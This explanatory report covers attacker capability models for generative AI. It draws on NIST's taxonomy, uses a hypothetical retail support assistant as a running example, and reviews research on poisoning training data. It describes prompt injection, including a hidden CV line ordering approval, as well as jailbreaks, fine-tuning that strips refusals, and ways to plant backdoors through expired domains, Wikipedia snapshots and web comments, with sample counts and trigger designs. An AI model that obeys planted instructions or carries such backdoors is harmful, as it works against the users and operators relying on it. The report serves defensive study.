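# Attacker capability models for generative AI: training-data control, query access, resource control and model control

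## Generative AI systems and what an attacker can control

An attacker capability model describes what an adversary can read, submit or change in an artificial intelligence system. Security researchers use it to work out which attacks that adversary could mount. Someone who can only type into a chat window has different options from someone who can edit the documents the system draws on, or the AI model itself. This report covers generative systems, which produce text, images and other media that resemble the data they learned from. The most familiar are large language models, which produce text.

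Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on generative AI partly by four attacker capabilities: control of training data, the ability to query the model, control of the resources a system reads while it runs, and control of the model's parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their taxonomy in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. It covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, but not break-ins to servers and networks, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity. Each capability applies at particular stages of turning raw text into a working product.

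### From web text to a released model

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that the program represents as a number. The predictions depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Training starts with pre-training, in which a developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

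Few developers publish details of their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text and academic PDFs, then continued on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge. Nobody can read through that much text, and the people who wrote it had no dealings with the developer. Vassilev and colleagues say that large models are exposed to planted data because developers scrape public sources in this way.

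Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further on smaller, chosen datasets so that it answers questions and declines some requests, a step called fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues first used examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 23.7 terabytes of pre-training data, 600 gigabytes for the middle stages and 180 gigabytes for everything after that, at four bytes per token. Because the data for these last stages is less than 1% of the size of the pre-training data, a fixed number of planted examples makes up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pre-training set.

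The developer then decides how other people reach the model. One option is to publish the weights as a file, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that it would be unable to add safeguards later or revoke access. The other option is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and accept inputs through an interface. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) observe in *Apertus 1.5*, their report on a Swiss family of open models, that the most capable models are available only through such an interface. The Apertus and Olmo teams published their training data and code as well as their weights, so outsiders can learn much more about how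 the models came to behave as they do.

### A support assistant on a hosted model

A hypothetical online retailer runs an automated support assistant. It rents the assistant's language model from a supplier, which runs the model on its own servers. The retailer has used the supplier's fine-tuning interface to train the model further on old support tickets, so that it answers the way the support staff used to.

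The retailer's developers have also written a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. In it, they instruct the model to be brief and polite and to refund only orders from the past thirty days. When a customer asks a question, the software searches the retailer's help pages and the customer's emails and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the retailer update the information the assistant uses by editing a page, without retraining the model.

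The assistant can also issue refunds, because its developers have given it a tool, which is a function that takes an order number and an amount. The model itself only produces text. To request a refund, it writes the tool's name, the order number and the amount in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a program that repeats this cycle of prompting a model, carrying out the action it selects and feeding back the result.

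Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software combines the system prompt, the returns page, the customer's earlier emails and the new message into the model's input. The model produces a refund request, the software executes it, the payment system returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply.

### One sequence of tokens

At least four parties contributed to the model's input in the kettle case: the developers, whoever wrote the returns page, the customer and the payment system. The retailer intends the developers' text as instructions and most of the rest as information, but the model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

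Developers mark the parts of a model's input. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a chat format in which special tokens show where each message begins and ends, and keywords show who wrote it. Training also taught the model to resolve conflicts by ranking system messages highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages, then tool outputs. An assistant that followed this ranking would disregard an order in a retrieved email. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the ranking is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

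Databases can keep data separate from commands. When a web form uses a parameterised query, the database engine treats whatever the visitor types as a value. Developers who skip this step expose themselves to SQL injection, in which an entry on the form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent protection, since they only predict the next token from the text so far. For example, if recruiting software asks a model to score CVs, an applicant can hide a line in a CV that orders the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

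Vassilev and colleagues also compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C accepts that the two look alike at first sight, but he considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query. He doubts that such a fix will ever exist.

Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs to the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. The telephone network did get a structural fix when a system that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working.

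*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal measure of how well models keep the two apart. None of the models tested scored high. Careful prompt wording and fine-tuning either barely improved the separation or made the models less useful. The models date from early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but current models still receive instructions and data in a single sequence. That sequence can also include images and sound. Xu and colleagues gave Apertus 1.5 a vocabulary of 266,440 entries, of which 131,072 stand for pieces of images and 4,096 for pieces of sound. If the retailer's assistant ran on such a model, the customer's photograph of the broken kettle would enter the same sequence as the refund policy.

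### The four capabilities

Training-data control is the ability to insert or modify some of the examples a model learns from, during pre-training or any later round of fine-tuning. An attacker can have this control without access to the developer's computers. Anyone who publishes a web page that a crawler collects has added text to the pool from which developers choose, although much of that pool is never used. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, started from 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and assembled a training mix of about 6 trillion. Outsiders can also supply fine-tuning data, as the people who wrote the retailer's old tickets did for its assistant, presumably without knowing it.

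Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs through the finished system's interface. Every ordinary user has it, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the degree of access varies. Some interfaces let the user adjust the temperature, which governs how random the output is, or push the model towards chosen tokens. Some return token probabilities along with the text. The retailer's customers get a chat box and a reply, while its developers, who call the supplier's interface directly, may see considerably more.

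Resource control is the ability to modify documents, web pages or other material that a system reads at runtime. It changes what the system looks up but not the weights, and an attacker can have it without being a user of the system. A customer has it over any email they send that the assistant retrieves, and an employee has it over the help pages. Resource control differs from training-data control in timing. A doctored help page can affect the next answer that draws on it, but stops affecting later conversations once someone corrects it. A doctored ticket has no effect until the retailer trains on it, and deleting the ticket after that does not change the weights back.

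Model control is the ability to modify a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues include both possession of openly released weights and use of a public fine-tuning interface. Someone who has the weights can change any of them directly, while someone with a fine-tuning account uploads examples that the supplier's procedure uses to produce new weights. In the second case, controlling the data gives some control over the model. The retailer's supplier has the first, stronger kind of model control over the assistant, and any employee who can log in to the fine-tuning account has the second.

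The table sets out who could touch which part of the support assistant.

| Person | Within reach | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat messages; emails that the assistant looks up | Query access; resource control |
| Web author | Pages that the supplier's crawler collects | Training-data control (pre-training) |
| Ticket writer | Old tickets in the fine-tuning set | Training-data control (fine-tuning) |
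| Model supplier | Pre-training data, weights, interface | Training-data control; query access; model control |
| Employee | Help pages, choice of tickets, fine-tuning account, according to role | Any of the four |

One person can appear in several rows. A customer who complained last year is also a ticket writer, and a web author would gain resource control if the retailer let the assistant search the open web. Some forms of access have no obvious row. For example, an employee who rewrites the refund function changes the system without touching the training data, the model or the documents the system reads. Vassilev and colleagues list control of a machine-learning algorithm's source code as a separate capability for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, but omit it from their list for generative AI.

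### What attackers want and what they know

Control is a separate matter from motive. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals:

- An attack on availability disrupts other people's use of the system, for example by leaving the retailer's customers without timely answers.
- An attack on integrity makes the system work against its purpose and for the attacker, as when the assistant refunds an order that nobody placed.
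- A privacy attack obtains restricted information, which could be another customer's emails, the tickets in the training set or the weights themselves.
- Misuse means getting around limits that the owner has put on the system's outputs, such as a refusal to give dangerous advice.

A customer using the chat box could pursue any of these. Someone seeking an undeserved refund could also try different routes, such as the chat box, a carefully worded email or a ticket that might later be included in a training set.

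What an attacker knows is also separate from what they can control. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and uses the same interfaces as ordinary users. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case, while Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical.

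Knowing a model's weights does not give an attacker control over every deployed copy. Suppose the retailer had skipped the fine-tuning and its supplier hosted gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI released it. Anyone could download the same file, inspect all 116.8 billion parameters and rewrite them. The downloader would then have model control over the downloaded copy, but the copy on the supplier's servers would stay the same. To affect the retailer's assistant, the downloader would still need to send it a message, alter something it reads, or get the modified weights installed in place of the originals.

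Downloading the model still helps the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues stress that read access to a model can be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify anything, and a private copy lets an attacker test inputs before sending one to the real system. Strictly, this attacker is still in the gray-box range, because OpenAI did not publish the training data. Someone who attacks a system built on Olmo 3 comes closer to white-box knowledge. Once the retailer fine-tunes the model on its tickets, the public weights only approximate the ones in use.

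The opposite combination, some control with little knowledge, is probably more common. A customer who emails the retailer can put text into the model's input while knowing almost nothing about the system, not even which model the retailer rents.

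## Which attacks each kind of control makes possible

An attacker's capabilities determine which actions they can take. The retailer's customers can email anything they like, but they cannot edit the returns page. Limits on money, time or attempts narrow the choice further. How well the attacker chooses among the remaining actions depends on what they know. An attack is feasible if at least one of those actions reaches the goal often enough.

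In symbols, let A(C) be the set of actions that capability C permits, cost(a) the cost of action a, B the budget, and p(a) the probability that action a achieves the goal. The attacker's best possible chance is

V(C, B) = max p(a), over all a in A(C) with cost(a) ≤ B

The attack is feasible if V(C, B) is at least t, the success rate the attacker needs. Knowledge matters because the attacker has to estimate p(a), and the action that looks best may have a true chance of success far below V.

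Suppose a customer wants a refund for an order that nobody placed, and can attack only by email. They have two possible wordings, one that works 10% of the time and one that works 1% of the time, and the retailer blocks a sender after seven emails. If each email succeeds or fails independently, seven emails with the better wording have a 1 − 0.9⁷ chance of producing a refund, or about 52%. With the worse wording, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. A customer who needs at least even odds can get them only by knowing which wording is better. If the retailer blocks senders after five emails, the best chance falls to about 41%, and the attack is no longer feasible for that customer.

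If the assistant stops reading emails altogether, the customer has no permitted action left, however much they know or can spend. Removing a capability is therefore a stronger defence than making an attack more expensive or less reliable. However, the assistant could then no longer look up what an honest customer wrote last week.

Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), a review of ten years of attacks on machine learning, write the problem in much the same way:

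D* ∈ argmax A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

D is the attacker's original material, such as a malicious program, and Φ(D) is the set of modified versions the attacker can produce. θ is what the attacker knows, and A is now a function that measures how effective the attack is, not a set of actions. The limits on Φ depend on the application; for example, an attacker who disguises malware has to keep it working.

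*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses the same form for prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction to follow. The attacker looks for the text most likely to make the model respond as they want. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. An attacker who can write only one short email therefore has far more options than anyone could try, and success depends heavily on which one they choose. In data that Damianakis and Psounis collected from two public competitions, only about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded.

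Nobody can search a set of that size for its maximum. An experiment tests only some attacks, so V is at least as high as the best result, but it could be much higher. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov of a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack, which suited linear detectors, succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinear design protected it. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues then used the gradient of the detector's score, which gives the direction in which changes to a file affect the score most, and evaded nonlinear detectors too. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method against PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

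### From two kinds of influence to four capabilities

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed an early classification of attacks by what the attacker influences. Their running example was an intrusion detector, which learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. A causative attack alters training by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training unchanged and gathers information by other means, such as probing the detector. They also distinguished attacks on a chosen target from attacks on any suitable target. They separated integrity attacks, which get an intrusion past the detector, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the detector becomes unusable.

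Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much data a causative attacker needs against a very simple detector. The detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training data, and retrains only on points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a target point far outside that radius, so they submit points at the edge of the radius, in the direction of the target, and each one moves the average closer to the target.

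If the detector starts with no data of its own and retrains after every point, the attacker's first point moves the centre by a full radius. The second moves it by half a radius, because the detector averages it with the first, and the third by a third of a radius. Moving the centre by two radii takes four points, by three radii 11, and by four radii 31. The attack is harder if the detector starts with N honest points, because moving the centre by d radii then takes at least N(eᵈ − 1) malicious points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius takes more than 1,700 malicious ones, even though the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data.

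Later researchers kept the basic division and added to it. The version that Biggio, Fumera and Roli review in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) includes privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier. Biggio and Roli then described an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. They tabulated attacks by goal and capability, with one row for control of training data and another for control of test data, meaning the inputs to a finished model. They left two cells empty, listing no attacks on availability through test data or on privacy through training data.

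Both cells now have entries. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks among attacks on availability. These attacks use ordinary queries to slow a model down or increase its energy use. They also list backdoor poisoning, which works through training data, among the privacy attacks on generative AI. An empty cell in such a table is weak evidence that an attack is impossible.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive AI: training-data control, query access, model control, testing-data control, label limit and source-code control. For generative AI, they keep only the first three and add resource control.

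Most of these changes probably follow from how generative systems work. Testing-data control is the ability to alter a deployed model's inputs, for example by changing a stop sign so that a car misreads it. In a generative system, different people may control the prompt and the retrieved documents, so it makes sense to separate query access from resource control. Label limit means that the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their categories. Pre-training on raw text has no such categories. The model learns to predict each next token, so whoever writes the text also supplies the correct answers.

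The previous edition, which NIST published in January 2024, listed training-data control, query access, source-code control and resource control as attacker capabilities for generative AI, but not model control. Under source-code control, Vassilev and colleagues described attackers who publish malicious models, or who hide code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file. The 2025 edition replaced source-code control with model control, which covers changes to the parameters but not hidden code in the file. This fits the 2025 edition's focus on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. However, in slides for a 2025 talk, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) still listed source-code control among attackers' capabilities and warned about model files that execute code.

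The earlier edition called the fourth goal abuse and defined it as repurposing a system for the attacker's own objectives, such as producing hate speech. The 2025 edition calls it misuse and requires the attacker to get around a technical restriction. Using an unrestricted model to write propaganda would meet the old definition but not the new one.

### Capabilities and goals in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues present a diagram that groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal and links each class of attack to attacker capabilities. Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour through the examples it learns from, while model poisoning alters the parameters directly. Either can be targeted, making the model fail on chosen inputs, or can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A direct prompting attack comes from the system's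 user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the system reads. Fine-tuning circumvention removes a model's refusals or other built-in safeguards by training it further.

The table rearranges the diagram as a grid, with more specific forms of an attack in brackets.

| Capability | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data control | Data poisoning | Data poisoning (targeted, backdoor) | Data poisoning (backdoor) | Data poisoning (backdoor) |
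| Query access | Direct prompting | Direct prompting | Direct prompting (prompt extraction, training-data extraction); model extraction | Direct prompting (jailbreaking) |
| Resource control | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection (leaking data from user interactions) | Indirect prompt injection |
| Model control | None listed | Model poisoning (targeted, backdoor) | Model poisoning (backdoor) | Fine-tuning circumvention |

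The diagram also includes increased computation under availability, meaning attacks that make a system do expensive extra work.

Fifteen of the sixteen cells contain an attack, so it is hard to infer what access an attacker needs from what they want. The attacker's capability mostly determines the method. A retailer worried about leaked customer emails has to consider all four rows, and monitoring the chat box covers only one. The sixteenth cell is probably not empty in practice. Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning as an attack on availability for predictive AI, and an employee with access to the retailer's fine-tuning account could presumably ruin the assistant by training it on nonsense.

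The 2025 edition also has an index that gives each attack an identification number, but it does not quite match the diagram. Under misuse, the index lists only prompt injection, with the number that the main text gives to direct prompting attacks, while the diagram also includes indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention. The diagram includes model extraction, which the index lists only in its half on predictive AI. The index also has entries that the diagram lacks, such as membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). It lists model poisoning under a separate heading for supply-chain attacks, whereas the diagram places it under integrity and privacy.

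Vassilev says the index should help companies build products that check compliance. A product that followed only the index would look for misuse through prompts and could miss a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses anything.

### Names that hide the control an attack needs

Researchers often speak of "poisoning" the documents that a RAG system searches. This requires resource control, not training-data control, because nobody retrains the model. The attacker doesn't have to insert instructions to the model. Changing the refund period on a retailer's help page from thirty days to ninety can be enough to produce a wrong answer.

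*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) argues that "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because an attacker might poison pre-training data, fine-tuning data, a RAG collection, the description of a tool or an agent's stored memory. The paper recommends dataset signing and scans for poisoned examples against someone who can influence training data. It recommends lists of approved sources and fewer privileges for the system against someone who controls outside documents. For example, a company that responded to a doctored help page by screening its training data would not remove the page.

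Other names cause similar confusion. Training-data extraction recovers training examples from a model's outputs, and model extraction works out a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour from its answers. Both require query access, but the attacker doesn't have to change the data or the model. The privacy part of NIST's index has an entry called "Training Data Attacks", which sounds like extraction, but its number refers to a passage on attacks during training.

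Researchers also disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis say that the two overlap but neither contains the other. Tricking a model into breaking its safety training is a jailbreak, but it isn't prompt injection if there is no system prompt or other user's instructions to override. If someone makes a translation tool write code, that is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. Who could mount an attack depends mostly on whether the text enters through the chat box or through a retrieved document, rather than on how the attack is classified.

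### Two other ways to classify attacks

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attackers into seven roles. The table gives the closest match for each role in NIST's list, though the matches are approximate.

| Attacker | Closest NIST capability | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box prompt user | Query access | Sends prompts and sees outputs |
| Adaptive query adversary | Query access | Sends many queries and learns from the responses |
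| External-content adversary | Resource control | Controls web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets or code repositories |
| Corpus or data adversary | Training-data control | Influences training, preference or evaluation data |
| Fine-tuning adversary | Model control; training-data control | Supplies fine-tuning data, add-on weights or model updates |
| Supply-chain adversary | Model control, in part | Tampers with model files, software packages, plug-ins or tool listings |
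| Insider or operator | Several | Has privileged access to prompts, logs, data or settings |

The prompt user and the adaptive adversary can take the same set of actions, A(C) in the formal model, but the adaptive adversary has a larger budget. The distinction is useful because a query limit restricts the adaptive adversary much more than someone who needs only one prompt. The last two roles include access that NIST's four capabilities leave out, such as control of plug-ins and logs, but the roles overlap, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang acknowledge. When they classified published papers, they also counted white-box access as a capability, while NIST treats it as knowledge.

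Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker wrote the text, rather than by the attacker's access. One class contains text formatted to look as if it came from a more trusted source, such as the system prompt. They also record whether the text arrived directly from the user or indirectly through a document, but treat this as a detail of delivery because an attacker can use the same wording either way. They think the taxonomies from NIST and other bodies share little beyond this division between direct and indirect attacks.

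PIAtlas suits people who build filters or test sets. Using 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets, Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used tests for agents cover only some of the possible constructions. But delivery may matter more to an attack's success than their scheme suggests. They summarise AI companies' rankings, which give a user's message medium authority and retrieved documents none. If a model has learned the ranking well, an order in an email should work less often than the same order in the chat box. PIAtlas also doesn't identify who could have delivered the text, which the retailer needs to know to decide whose access to restrict.

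### Cost, probability and amount of control

NIST's grid shows which attack routes exist but not how difficult they are. The 2024 publication states that quantifying the likelihood of attacks is beyond its scope. The grid puts someone who wrote one of the retailer's old support tickets in the same row as someone who wrote ten thousand, although their chances of changing the model could be very different.

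Some researchers grade how much control an attacker has. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) ranks four kinds of access to data from weakest to strongest: reading it, injecting it, modifying it and "logically" corrupting it. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring a model's accuracy under attacks of increasing strength, such as larger numbers of poisoned examples, and plotting the results as a curve. The model that is most accurate without an attack may be the least accurate under a strong one, so testing at a single strength can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

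For simple learning problems, Barreno and colleagues cite a proof by Kearns and Li that a learner can generally keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 5%, that is just under 4.8% of the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the algorithms behind modern AI systems lack the kind of security proofs found in cryptography, so estimates of how much control an attacker needs come mainly from experiments.

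## Training-data control: poisoning a model through what it learns from

To poison a model through its training data, an attacker has to get examples into the dataset, and those examples have to change what the model does. Researchers spent years studying the second step and mostly assumed the first was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines that assumption and describes two ways an outsider could get examples into a dataset.

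### Getting text into a dataset

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Each developer downloads the images afresh, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. They bought some expired domains themselves, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. When they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of the data, the trained model mislabeled a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They looked for signs of malicious use of the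 method and found none.

The other way to poison training data is through Wikipedia, which doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot that catches a malicious edit keeps it permanently. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with eighteen months of records of how quickly editors undid changes, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect edit limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

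Wikipedia makes up a very small part of modern training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a route that reaches the rest of the web: comment sections. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

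They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of simulated comments. The Olmo 3 developers' filters then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 dataset.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who could find suitable pages in advance would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting instead of spamming real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or bot detection. Another developer's filters could also give a different figure. They also tested online advertisements,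 which didn't work because the crawler doesn't save the advertisement's text.

### How a poisoned example changes a model

During pre-training, the developer's software adjusts the weights for a poisoned document just as it does for any other. Suppose the document contains ordinary prose, then an odd string such as a made-up word, then a long run of random tokens. The model predicts more prose and gives the random tokens very low probabilities, so the software makes large corrections. Because the random tokens differ in every poisoned document, the model can't learn which one comes next, but it can learn to spread its predictions over the whole vocabulary once the odd string has appeared. After enough such documents, the string works as a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish whenever a user includes it.

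Clean documents do little to undo this, probably because they almost never contain the trigger. Training a model on a million recipes corrects its predictions about recipes but gives it no direct evidence about what should follow a made-up trigger word.

A backdoor like this is one of three kinds of data poisoning that researchers distinguish. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and compared each resulting model with a clean one of the same size. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model gave the average token a probability of 1%. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law:

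Δ ≈ C εᵃ

A simple argument gives a = 2. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is flat around the best weights, so the damage grows with the square of the movement. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that the argument fails because of rare but informative examples. In either case, the damage depends on the poisoned share, so an attacker who wants to ruin a model generally needs more poison as the dataset grows.

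Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a chosen subject. It needs no trigger, so any user who asks about that subject may get the altered answer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data with invented conversations in which an assistant always prefers one brand of printer to another or gets a geographical fact wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a denial-of-service attack, in which the model produces gibberish. Despite its name, the attack is a backdoor rather than availability poisoning, because the model works normally until the trigger appears. They suggest that website owners could put the trigger on their pages to stop AI systems from using the content, since any system that retrieved one of those pages would fail to give a useful answer.

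### How many documents a backdoor needs

Zhang and colleagues assumed in most of their experiments that the attacker controls 0.1% of the pre-training data, or a billion tokens for every trillion in the dataset. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be much harder to poison because they are trained on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether successful poisoning depends on that share.

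The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio taken from earlier work on getting the best model for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

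Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 opening passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

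The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this made hardly any difference to the attack's success. Models of different sizes also developed the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

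The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, they would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. One person could write and publish 250 web pages, but producing 155,000 would take automation, and the attacker would have to repeat the effort on a larger scale for each bigger model.

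This result is very different from what Barreno and colleagues found for an intrusion detector, where honest data dilutes the attack, because honest data rarely covers the inputs that activate a backdoor. The result is also compatible with Kearns and Li's proof that an attacker may need to control almost 5% of the examples. Their proof concerns errors over all inputs, and a backdoored model makes no extra errors until someone uses the trigger.

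To check that the finding wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the percentage. But when a large part of each batch was poisoned, the models needed more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because they had received fewer separate updates from them.

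One variant of the experiment used batches made up entirely of poisoned text. The backdoor worked reliably after about four batches of 1,024 sequences each, or roughly 4,000 poisoned sequences. The number of poisoned samples required stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew, but the figure of 250 applies only to a very simple behaviour and to poison scattered thinly through the data.

Souly and colleagues then continued training some of the Pythia models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps. The share of triggered prompts that produced German fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Even two backdoors that worked almost perfectly at first could fade at different rates, and the study had too few cases to explain why.

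#### The same test in fine-tuning

A developer might hope to protect a fine-tuning dataset by adding a lot of clean examples. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, here the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answered. They fitted a curve to the results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

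success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this curve, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas fit the same data, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how little dataset size matters.

The researchers got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German on more than 80% of triggered questions, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, or the size of each adjustment to the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. The attack needed 20 examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

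The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of the Llama fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. So clean examples, a weak defence when mixed with the poison, work much better when they come after it.

### Harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish and a change of language are convenient to measure because a model can produce them during pre-training. Most attackers would presumably want a more useful behavior, which would need to survive fine-tuning. The evidence on whether poisoned behaviors do so is mixed.

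Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied standard fine-tuning on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: the gibberish backdoor, the slanted beliefs, and a backdoor that makes a model repeat the private text in its prompt. The gibberish backdoor persisted even with 0.001% of the data poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to make the model answer harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared, did not survive fine-tuning.

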